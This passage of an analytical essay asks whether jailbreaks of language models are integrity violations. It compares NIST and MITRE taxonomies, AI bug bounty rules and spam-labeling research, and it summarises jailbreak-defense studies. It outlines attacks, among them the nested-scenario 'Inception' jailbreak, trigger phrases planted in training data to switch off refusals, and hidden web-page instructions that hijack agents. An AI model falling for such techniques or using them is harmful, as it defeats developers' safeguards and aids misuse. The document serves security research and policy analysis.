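The misuse category still depends on a ground truth, which is now the owner's restrictions. We only have to ask what the owner meant to prevent, not what a correct answer would be, and the owner may be able to tell us. If the owner's documents and filters imply different answers, though, calling the attack misuse enablement won't resolve the conflict.

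The definition also excludes misuse that doesn't circumvent a technical restriction. If the thief with the stolen code asks for a list of the code's vulnerabilities and gets one, the thief has broken the usage policy without circumventing any such restriction. Excluding this case seems right for a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, but it makes NIST's "misuse enablement" much narrower than "misuse".

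### Four cases compared

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *LLM Jailbreak* defines jailbreaking as getting past a model's guardrails to elicit outputs "the model is intended to withhold". This definition explicitly depends on someone's intention. The entry doesn't specify where to find that intention, although it describes one strategy as gradually crossing "policy boundaries".

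ATLAS sorts techniques by what they achieve for an attacker at a given step, so it can include jailbreaks without classifying them as either integrity attacks or misuse. It associates them with defense evasion, which here means getting past the model's guardrails, for instance to obtain information or harmful content. It also associates them with privilege escalation, which generally means gaining more access than one is supposed to have, for instance by getting a model to use tools on the attacker's behalf. Defense evasion is a broader term than evasion in the machine learning sense. MITRE also counts changes to a model's weights as jailbreaks, such as fine-tuning a downloaded model until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call that "fine-tuning circumvention" and reserve "jailbreak" for prompts.

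The table applies these schemes and the integrity view to four cases. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, because no scheme discusses all four cases in these terms.

| Case | Integrity view | NIST, 2023 edition | NIST, 2025 edition | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains prohibited text | Integrity | Abuse | Misuse enablement | Jailbreak, for defense evasion |
| Hidden instructions in a web page alter a summary | Integrity | Integrity and abuse | Integrity | Not a jailbreak unless it overrides a guardrail |
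| A user gets an agent to run an unauthorized database query | Integrity | Abuse, or privacy if it reveals private data | Integrity, and privacy if it reveals private data | Jailbreak, for privilege escalation, if it overrides a guardrail |
| A planted trigger switches off refusals | Integrity | Abuse, when someone uses it for harm | Integrity when planted, misuse enablement when used | Jailbreak, if changing the model's weights in training counts |

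The altered summary is the easiest case for the integrity view, because a reader can see that it is wrong by comparing it with the page, without consulting a usage policy. NIST's separate category for misuse is most useful for the prohibited text, which can't be checked this way.

The database query is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues say that a user may violate integrity by manipulating an agent's tools, for example to execute the attacker's own commands in SQL, a database language. But the attacker here is the user, and the agent may write and run the query competently, which were both reasons for putting jailbreaks in a separate category. If the owner had also tried to block such queries, the attack would also meet the definition of misuse enablement.

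The difference may be that the query acts directly on the owner's systems, whereas prohibited text only reaches the user. But this distinction is narrow. A chatbot that writes a malicious query, which the user then runs, has enabled misuse, while the 2025 edition calls it an integrity violation if an agent runs the same query itself. As developers give models more tools, a single jailbreak could easily lead to both.

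A planted trigger involves two acts, possibly by different people. Someone tampers with the training data so that the model learns to drop its refusals whenever a certain word or phrase appears, and later someone types it. Vassilev and colleagues describe such a trigger as a universal jailbreak. Their index lists this kind of poisoning under integrity and privacy but not misuse, though their diagram of attacks seems to include it under misuse as well. Both classifications are reasonable. Planting the trigger is unauthorized manipulation of the model itself, so it violates system integrity in the ordinary sense, even if nobody ever uses the trigger. Someone who later finds the phrase online and types it in is getting around the model's restrictions like any other jailbreaker, without altering the model.

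## The case that most jailbreaks are content problems, not vulnerabilities

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. A company has to state in advance which reports it will pay for, so its rules give a good idea of what it considers a vulnerability. Most of these rules exclude jailbreaks, though the companies generally still want to hear about them as complaints about what a model wrote.

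### What the programs exclude

OpenAI took this position when it opened its first bug bounty in 2023. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless a problem also had a verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. The company said model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them on a separate form so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

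Later that year, Google (2023) published a table of the AI attacks it would and would not reward. It excluded jailbreaks that produce prohibited or false content "in your own session", but accepted attacks that reliably make a "security control" misclassify something for an attacker's gain. Google would presumably have paid someone who disguised malware to get it past an AI scanner, a classic integrity attack, but not someone who disguised a request to get it past a chatbot's guardrail. If a guardrail is itself a security control, as Qi and colleagues' argument implies, it is hard to see why Google should treat the two cases differently.

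In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, but still excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that such a program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) gave a more practical reason. They want people to report unsafe content through each product's feedback function because it records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training".

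In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose real risks but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program too. It won't pay for policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or to give information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it could fix in discrete steps.

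The same program does pay up to $7,500 for attacks in which a third party plants text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI offers far more for conventional security flaws. Its main program now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

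### Reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

One reason for these exclusions is that a jailbreak may have no discrete fix. If a web server shows one customer's messages to another, a programmer can usually change some code and confirm that the leak has stopped. A model's refusals come from training, so there is no equivalent code to change. More training might block one wording of a request but miss another, or make the model refuse harmless requests.

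Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction. A security loophole "requires a fix", whereas the risk of abuse is often inherent in a useful feature, which the company should protect from abuse without switching it off. For example, removing a chatbot's ability to write code would stop it from writing ransomware, but would also make it useless for programming.

The lack of a fix is a good reason not to pay for a report, since a bounty is meant to give engineers something they can act on. It matters much less to whether a system's integrity is impaired, since a system that will take two years to repair is impaired in the meantime. Anthropic even treats the lack of a near-term fix as a possible reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. The exception is a case where no guardrail could have done better, as when the thief and the employee send identical messages.

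AI companies could accept that jailbreaks are integrity attacks and still object to the word "vulnerability". A vulnerability is usually a particular weakness that someone can find and fix. If a model's refusals are generally unreliable, a jailbreak might violate the model's integrity without revealing such a weakness.

There may also be too many jailbreaks to pay for individually. Neither company gives this as a separate reason, although OpenAI hints at it with the phrase "individual, discrete bugs". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Universal jailbreaks work consistently across a wide variety of harmful requests. Paying $7,500 for each of 200 such jailbreaks would cost $1.5 million,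 and many of the reports might describe the same underlying weakness.

That argument is about budgets. A guardrail that people can bypass in 200 ways is surely no more intact than one with a single known gap.

The last reason, that the output does little harm, is harder to separate from integrity. If a developer prohibits rude language and a user makes the model swear, the guardrail has failed by Qi and colleagues' standard, but OpenAI can reasonably decline to pay for such a trivial failure.

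But harm can also be part of the rule that defines an error, as in the policy on illicit behavior that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. If an answer only repeats information from the first page of search results, it might not lower the barrier to harmful action. The policy would then allow it, and the person reporting a "jailbreak" would have found a correct response that the model should perhaps have given the first time. So harm affects whether there was an integrity violation only when the policy refers to harm. Otherwise it affects only how much the violation matters.

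### Jailbreaks that count as vulnerabilities

Some security organizations do treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In April 2025 it gave a vulnerability number, VU#667211, to two jailbreaks, which it describes in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In the first, called Inception, the user asks a model to imagine a scenario, then a second scenario inside it where the model behaves as if it had no guardrails. In the second, the user asks the model how it should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and prohibited questions.

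Almost the same wording worked on many services. Inception affected eight, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other jailbreak affected seven of those. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own", but thought their systemic nature made a motivated attacker more likely to use them, for instance to write malware or phishing emails. It did not compare the outputs with each company's policy, and probably didn't need to, because most developers prohibit what was in its examples.

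DeepSeek considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It said the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it received, so nothing confidential had leaked. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as not affected by Inception. But DeepSeek also promised to keep improving the model's protections and did not deny in its statement that the jailbreak worked, so the disagreement seems to be over how to classify it.

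CERT/CC also reported that various companies had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It sent its first notifications on March 6 and published the note on April 25, so at least some of these changes probably took about seven weeks or less. This is relevant to Google's argument that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

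The two sides may have different repairs in mind. Retraining a model to recognize danger in any wording could well take a long time, while updating a separate classifier to catch a known trick could be quick. The CERT/CC case is some evidence that repairs can be quick, but we can't tell from the note whether slightly different versions of the jailbreaks still worked afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long developers take to fix the jailbreaks they learn about, which would give both sides better evidence.

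They also tried Google's feedback channels. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgment and has nowhere to describe how the jailbreak works. This is a serious limitation if the jailbreak is universal, because the flagged response is one example of what the method can produce, and Google would have to work out the method itself.

Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, takes a position between these two approaches. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classifies most weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws". It treats a weakness as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Transluce expects a small minority of weaknesses to qualify, including universal jailbreaks. The requirement of wide agreement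 bears most directly on integrity, because it limits vulnerabilities to cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the model should have done.

Anthropic accepts only one kind of jailbreak as a security report, cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It opened a channel for them on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, after a dispute with the US government over the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It rates each jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing tools, so a real bypass can still receive the lowest rating.

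### A test with fixed questions

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2026, it turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private program, the Bio Bounty, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The program began with GPT-5.6 and is meant to cover later models. To win, a participant must defeat a "predefined biosafety challenge".

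In the contest for the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed could win the full $25,000, which limited what OpenAI would have to spend if hundreds of prompts worked.

This gives OpenAI a small ground truth that it can use without interpreting its whole policy. In the notation used earlier, it picks five requests and sets *y* = 1 for each before the contest starts, so nobody has to decide later whether a borderline question was acceptable or whether the person asking had a good reason. If one prompt gets answers to all five, the guardrails have produced five false negatives.

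The other conditions prevent some of the usual arguments about jailbreaks. The chat is clean, so nothing earlier in it can have changed what a question meant. Requiring one prompt for all five questions makes it less likely that a participant has merely turned a prohibited question into a permissible one, since the same trick would have to work five times. Because the prompt must not trigger moderation, the result reflects the model and its filters together. OpenAI's earlier *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single universal prompt that got ten questions answered, but $10,000 to the first team that needed several prompts.

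A prompt that defeats the challenge shows that the guardrails failed on those questions. If nobody defeats it, that is modest evidence about biological risks and almost none about ransomware. OpenAI still needs a judge to decide whether the model "successfully" answered a question, because an answer might be vague or get an important step wrong.

The Bio Bounty counts against the argument that jailbreaks don't suit bounties because they have no direct fix. Its jailbreaks involve the same kind of model, and presumably many of the same techniques, as those OpenAI excludes elsewhere, yet the reward is more than six times the maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The obvious difference is how much harm the answers could do. Other organizations pay for jailbreaks too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading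 companies' models. Payments are therefore better evidence of which failures worry the people paying than of which failures violate integrity.

### Who grades the reports

Even a narrow ground truth is of limited use to outsiders who can't see it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that OpenAI and Anthropic grade submissions to their private weapons-related bounties against rubrics that participants never see. A jailbreak that one company rates most serious might hardly interest another. Developers also like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to underrate successful attacks.

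Both writers have experience of this system. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training program MATS, has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for them before release. They don't show that any company has deliberately marked down a report, which would be hard to do. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding, and Anthropic's private program forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. A participant who thinks a grade is wrong can't show the evidence to an independent expert unless the company agrees.

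Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working prompt before the developer has blocked it could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs should cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want developers to publish the rubric in enough detail for a biologist or security expert to tell whether a submission qualifies. Ideally, they would also have developers let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders could overrule the expert but would have to include each time they did so in published statistics.

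In a claim about integrity, the rubric plays the role of *y* because it determines which answers count as failures. Suppose a participant gets a model to describe four steps of a dangerous procedure, and OpenAI rejects the submission because a fifth is missing. Unless the rubric is published, the participant knows only that OpenAI did not count the answer as a success, and another biologist cannot check whether the fifth step was necessary.

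## Whether a classifier's correct output was ever independent of a chosen rule

Because OpenAI chose the rules in its rubric, a critic could say that a chatbot that breaks them has only disobeyed a company, whereas a filter that delivers spam has made a real mistake. Rando and colleagues make a similar contrast. They call the field's older problems, such as getting a spam message marked as safe, well defined, because researchers could measure success as a loss of accuracy on a test set. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defense against jailbreaks, likewise says that researchers have no common standard for when a jailbreak has succeeded, since responses range from refusal through partial help to full compliance.

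However, somebody assigned the labels in a test set. If those labels also depended on a chosen rule, spam filters and chatbots may have more in common than the critic thinks.

### How much of a label is a decision

Digit recognition is the case where the correct output depends least on a chosen rule. If a bank's machine reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, it is wrong because the customer meant 7. Numerals are a human convention, but the company that built the machine does not decide which digit the customer wrote.

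We can observe what a program does, but whether it is malware also depends on who authorized it. A tool that lets someone control a computer remotely is useful to a company's support staff and dangerous if a thief installs it, even though the file may be identical.

Antivirus companies call some programs "potentially unwanted". Suppose a free video player also installs a browser toolbar and changes the user's search engine, and mentions this in terms the user clicked through. Each antivirus company has to decide how prominent that notice must be, so two companies could agree on everything the installer does and still label it differently.

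Whether a message is spam depends on whether the recipient wants it, and whether a comment is toxic depends on what the community will tolerate. An insult between old friends may be affectionate, while the same words to a stranger would get the writer banned.

This order is approximate, because each task has easy and hard cases. Few people would dispute that an email impersonating a bank to steal passwords belongs in the junk folder. Jailbreaks also vary. Getting a chatbot to write working ransomware is close to the malware case, while getting it to swear is closer to the toxic comment.

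### Gray mail

Email researchers learned how much spam labels vary by comparing the labels different people gave the same message. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007) studied gray mail, messages "that could reasonably be considered either spam or good", such as newsletters and legitimate advertisements. They cite an estimate that two-thirds of email users want unsolicited commercial email from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third consider it spam. They examined 418 Hotmail messages by hand and judged 163 (39%) to be gray.

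The right label can also change over time. Yih and colleagues note that people who tire of a newsletter often report it as spam instead of unsubscribing. This month's issue may then be spam to someone who wanted last month's, even if the two are almost the same.

*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) measured the disagreement on a larger scale. Hotmail was asking more than 200,000 volunteers a day to label a message from their own incoming mail. From 2.67 million messages labeled in April and May 2007, the researchers picked out 41,068 campaigns, groups of at least five nearly identical messages. Only a third of the messages in these campaigns came from campaigns whose recipients all chose the same label.

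Some of the disagreement could have been misclicks, so Chang and colleagues also did a stricter count, which included only campaigns that between 20% and 80% of recipients had called spam. Gray mail made up 21.2% of all messages by the first count and 8.1% by the stricter one. The true share may be higher, because the method missed small campaigns.

Chang and colleagues then treated the disagreement as noise and replaced every label in a campaign with the majority's choice. This barely improved the filter when they did it to the training data, but it made the same filter look much better when they did it to the test data. The accuracy that Rando and colleagues call straightforward to measure thus depended on whose labels were used. Chang and colleagues considered the majority rule unfair to users who disagreed with it, and wrote that messages users disagree about have "no globally correct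 label".

To solve this, they let the label depend on the recipient as well as the message, in effect giving each person their own threshold. They tested this on mail from senders with mixed records, who send much of the gray mail. When each filter wrongly blocked 10% of good mail, the ordinary one caught 38.2% of the spam and the personalized one caught 60.8%. In the earlier notation, they replaced *y(x)* with *y(x, u)*, the same change needed for the thief and the employee. But a mail service can learn about *u* from each user's past reports, while a chatbot usually can't check whether someone owns the code they paste in.

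Mail services also classify bulk mail differently. Microsoft's *Hotmail rolls out features to help deal with gray mail* (2012) explains that Hotmail's and Gmail's bulk mail categories lean towards legitimate senders, while another filter groups reputable and dubious marketers together. Two filters could therefore label the same newsletter differently even though both work as their builders intended.

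### Whether consent provides a standard

Someone defending the contrast could reply that every spam label still has a basis in fact, because each recipient either wants a message or doesn't, and the filter's builder can't change that by rewriting a policy. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because a jailbreak's victims are usually outside the conversation and the developer has to decide on their behalf.

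Consent differs from a private rubric because it lets someone other than the filter's builder decide that the filter made a mistake, and that person usually has nothing to gain from protecting the builder's reputation. With a private rubric, the same company may build the guardrail, write the rule and grade the result.

Recipients don't always know whether they want a message until they have read it, so the correct label may not exist yet when the filter has to classify it. *Shades of Gray*, a study of ambiguous email, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose, because they weren't sure whether it was spam.

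Someone also has to decide that consent is the right test. A mail service should block a message that pretends to come from the recipient's bank, even if the recipient believes it and wants to reply. An employer may block newsletters that its staff enjoy. In both cases, the service or employer has chosen a rule that overrides what the recipient wants, much as a chatbot's developer does.

Consent makes a spam label independent of the filter's builder in many cases, but the label still depends on some choices. A developer's policy could even be clearer in one respect, because everyone who sends the same request in the same circumstances can get the same answer under it, whereas two recipients of one newsletter can disagree about whether it is spam and both be right.

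### Three ways to define an adversarial error

Even after someone has chosen the labels, researchers have to decide which label to compare with the classifier's output. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Suppose an attacker changes an input *x* into *x′*, *f* is the classifier's output and *y* is the true label. The attack succeeds if:

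- *f(x′)* ≠ *y(x′)*, so the output is wrong for the changed input (the "error region" definition);
- *f(x′)* ≠ *y(x)*, so the output differs from the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*, so the output differs from the classifier's earlier output ("prediction change").

The definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original correctly and the change did not affect the true label. Diochnos and colleagues say both assumptions are reasonable for some image problems, where the two pictures look the same to people and human perception determines the true label. Even in these problems, they mention altered images so confusing that a person with limited time might answer "I do not know".

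Jailbreaks often break one of these two assumptions. The table applies the definitions to five cases in which the model answers the changed request. For the code review, *y* comes from the usage policy's rule on security research.

| Original request | Changed request, which the model answers | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, refused | The same request, worded politely | Success | Success | Success |
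| Ransomware, refused | How ransomware works in general, which the policy allows | No | Success | Success |
| An employee's authorized code review, wrongly blocked | The same review, reworded | No | No | Success |
| Ransomware, wrongly answered | The same request, reworded | Success | Success | No |
| How ransomware works, answered | The same question, plus a demand for working code | Success | No | No |

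Prediction change requires no ground truth, so a researcher only has to notice that a refusal has become an answer. But it counts the employee who finally gets a permitted answer as a successful attacker, and it misses a model that would have written ransomware without an attack. The corrupted-instance definition is close to the method of Xu and colleagues and has the same drawback, since it counts the general explanation as a jailbreak.

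Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake. A claim about integrity also requires this definition. If a guardrail agreed with the policy on every possible request, no attack could succeed under this definition, but many could still count as successes under the other two.

The choice can greatly change how robust a classifier appears. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple rules that apply only when every feature on a list is present. Suppose a message is spam if it has two particular features, but a filter has learned to require 20, including those two. Each feature appears at random in half of all messages. The average number of changes needed to reverse the filter's output is

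*k*/2 + 2<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *k* is the number of features the filter requires. For *k* = 20, that is about 10 changes, so the filter looks hard to fool. Yet it takes only about one change on average to produce an error. A quarter of messages already have both true features, half lack one of them, and a quarter lack both. Adding what is missing turns a harmless message into spam, and the filter almost always lets it through.

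The attacker in this example changes what the correct output is, while the filter's actual output stays the same. Someone might do the same to a chatbot whose guardrail has learned too narrow a definition of ransomware. They could start with an acceptable question about encryption and add demands until the policy prohibits the request, without ever having to get around a refusal.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* combines two of these approaches, because its headline number is the change in how often responses break its written standard when prompts are altered. Across eight models with public weights, 11.08% of responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe by that standard, compared with 18.65% under attack. The "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points is the increase associated with the attacks.

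Three of the models produced fewer unsafe responses to the altered prompts than to the originals. MLCommons suggests that they may have resisted the attacks, failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak could score well on the gap between altered and original prompts while still answering plainly worded harmful requests.

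### The Purple Problem

Even with the right definition of error, a jailbreak can succeed because the developer described the prohibited outputs badly or because the model failed to follow a good description. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) call the describing part of a defense "definition" and the following part "enforcement". To study enforcement alone, they chose an unambiguous rule under which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital P.

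ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions meant to elicit the word, on 17 topics such as science, sports and fairy tales, and 285 of them were set aside for testing. The models tested, Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, each had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Before any special training, the models avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers.

Kim and colleagues then used pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, to train the models to prefer the one without. All three models avoided the word on every test question. When Llama-IT was asked what you get by mixing red and blue, it now described a color "intermediate between the two". An alternative training method did slightly worse, with scores from 90.9% to 100%.

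The researchers next ran an automated search for text that, when added to a question, would make the models say "purple". The search had full access to each model's internals, which outsiders don't have with most commercial chatbots. With the added text, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

After more training on examples of this attack, the models again avoided the word on almost every question, even with added text they had not seen before. But when the researchers repeated the search against the newly trained models, Llama-IT avoided the word only 8.7% of the time, Vicuna 0% and Llama-2-chat 7.7%. The search did take longer, though. For Llama-IT, it took 100 steps against the original model, more than 500 after the first training and 2,300 after the second.

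Screening or rewriting the questions didn't reliably stop attacks either. Kim and colleagues tried three such defenses, and after they adapted the attack to each one, the models avoided the word between 0% and 37.5% of the time.

A plain output filter can enforce the rule by searching every answer for "purple" before the user sees it. No rewording of the question can get the word past an exact search. Trained models broke the same rule almost every time, but their failures are not evidence against the definition, because the rule is trivial to enforce by other means.

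### What an exact rule leaves out

The filter succeeds because the rule ignores meaning. Llama-IT's answer about red and blue obeys the rule but still tells the user roughly what they wanted to know. If the developer had wanted to keep users from learning about the color, the filter would have let that answer through. *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes rules about the form of an output from rules about its meaning, and argues that a filter for meaning can face an undecidable problem, one that no program can solve in every case. It adds that users can assemble a prohibited result from several permitted answers. Still, a person can often recognize ransomware, even if no program can recognize every instance of it.

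Kim and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks also replaced judgments about meaning with checks a program could run. One counted an output as toxic if Perspective API, an automated scoring tool, scored it above 0.5. The researchers blocked every output above that score. Because the filter and the grader were the same program, measured toxicity inevitably fell to 0%, from 41% for GPT-4 and 92.1% for Claude.

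That doesn't make the score a good definition of toxicity. Kim and colleagues cite research that found Perspective API wrongly rates German text as more toxic, and the rating can only be wrong if toxicity is something other than the score. They also applied another benchmark's grading classifier to answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and it rejected 64.3% of the answers. We can call these rejections mistakes because people can read the answers and see that they are harmless.

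In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested defenses meant to enforce a narrow rule against giving practical, detailed help with making a bomb. A word search could not enforce this rule. The researchers used human judges because an automated grader could be reused as a filter, which would make it a perfect defense "by construction". The judges followed a written rubric, and at least two had to agree on borderline cases. Even though the rule was narrow, every defense failed against at least one kind of attack, including the researchers' own classifier, which missed one of 321 existing jailbreaks.

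More recent training has made exact rules harder to break. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on tasks such as avoiding a banned word or keeping a PIN secret, while another model kept generating new attacks. A short program graded each answer. They then paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the Purple Problem, where the attacks came from a search with access to the model's internals instead of from people.

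Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't grade them objectively. Yet the training also helped with safety rules that require judgment. When the model received a written safety policy, its rate of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Practice at following rules with clear answers seems to have helped the model follow less exact ones.

### Whether a rule is enough

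"Purple" was a wrong output only because Kim and colleagues adopted a rule against it, since it is usually the right answer to a question about mixing paint. Once they had adopted the rule, they could count every failure exactly, and nobody reading the same outputs could reasonably get a different total. Ground truth in this sense requires only a rule that settles cases and is separate from whatever enforces it.

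So a jailbreak can be an error even though the developer chose the policy. The critic can object that the Purple Problem is too easy. If a program can apply a rule exactly, the developer can use that program as the filter, and no jailbreak will get past it. Developers need trained guardrails for rules that no simple program can apply, and people are more likely to dispute how those rules apply.

In digit recognition, people nearly always agree on whether a handwritten mark is a 7, even though nobody has a short, exact formula for what makes it one. A content policy could work the same way if people could apply it reliably, however hard it was to turn into code.

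Rando and colleagues themselves suggest that scientists concentrate on formal, well-defined parts of the problem, but they also think an attack on a less well-defined problem is worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear. This suggests a better version of the objection, that developers' policies leave too many cases unsettled. A category can still be usable with a fair number of unsettled cases, as gray mail shows. At least 8% of Hotmail's messages had no label that suited all their recipients, but someone who misspelled a drug's name to get an ad for fake pills past the filter was still evading it. Whether a chatbot's policy is as usable depends on how often people who apply it separately give the same answer.

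## How consistently written policies can be applied

Researchers can measure how consistently a policy is applied by giving the same cases to several people and counting how often they agree. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses "consequential ambiguity" for the disagreement that arises when people with different values and jobs decide whether specific actions fit a written policy. A rule can be vague without causing much disagreement. For example, nearly everyone would agree that "excessive noise" covers a jackhammer at midnight. "Medical advice" sounds clearer, but people may disagree about whether it covers a chatbot telling someone to drink more water for a headache.

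Raw agreement can be misleading because two people who almost always answer "compliant" will usually agree even if neither has read the policy. Researchers therefore often report kappa or alpha. Both use the same scale as the score for Rao and colleagues' annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two annotators independently review 120 episodes in which AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.686 on whether the agent had done the task correctly but only 0.306 on whether it had followed the company's policy. These policies cover matters such as when an agent may cancel a reservation, which one might expect to be easier to settle than whether an answer is harmful.

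### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a chatbot developer's own document, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one of the two values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

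Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favoring it, and placed each model's answer on the scale. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies may disagree simply because their developers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at five OpenAI models, which all come under the same Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the whole document, a request and an answer, and decided by majority vote whether the answer complied. All five models passed in 76.1% of 1,000 randomly sampled scenarios, and all five failed in 1.1%. Where the models disagreed strongly with each other, all five passed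 in only 17.9% of scenarios and all five failed in 5.1%.

If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that passes. Zhang and colleagues found requests that carried some risk but could have come from a legitimate researcher. Helping would break the specification's safety principles, and refusing would break its instruction to assume the user's best intentions. In the notation used for guardrails, the specification assigns both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0 to the same request.

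The judges also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, but judges who flagged answers at random at their respective rates would agree about half the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.42 for all three.

In one case, a parent asked a model for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, judging that leaving out well-established theories violated the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the specification rather than carelessness.

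These figures probably understate how often the Model Spec gives a clear answer, since the researchers designed every request to create a conflict. They are also weak evidence about requests involving biological and chemical weapons. Safety measures blocked many attempts to write such requests, so the figures include too few genuine cases, which may be the ones where a developer's policy is clearest.

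*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tests the more modest requirement that a company's model satisfy the company's own specification when another copy of the model is the judge. The researchers split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and selected 20 test prompts for each. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64, where 1 means the judge found every answer compliant. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce both good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use. A model that misreads a rule might misread it the same way when judging, although scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar.

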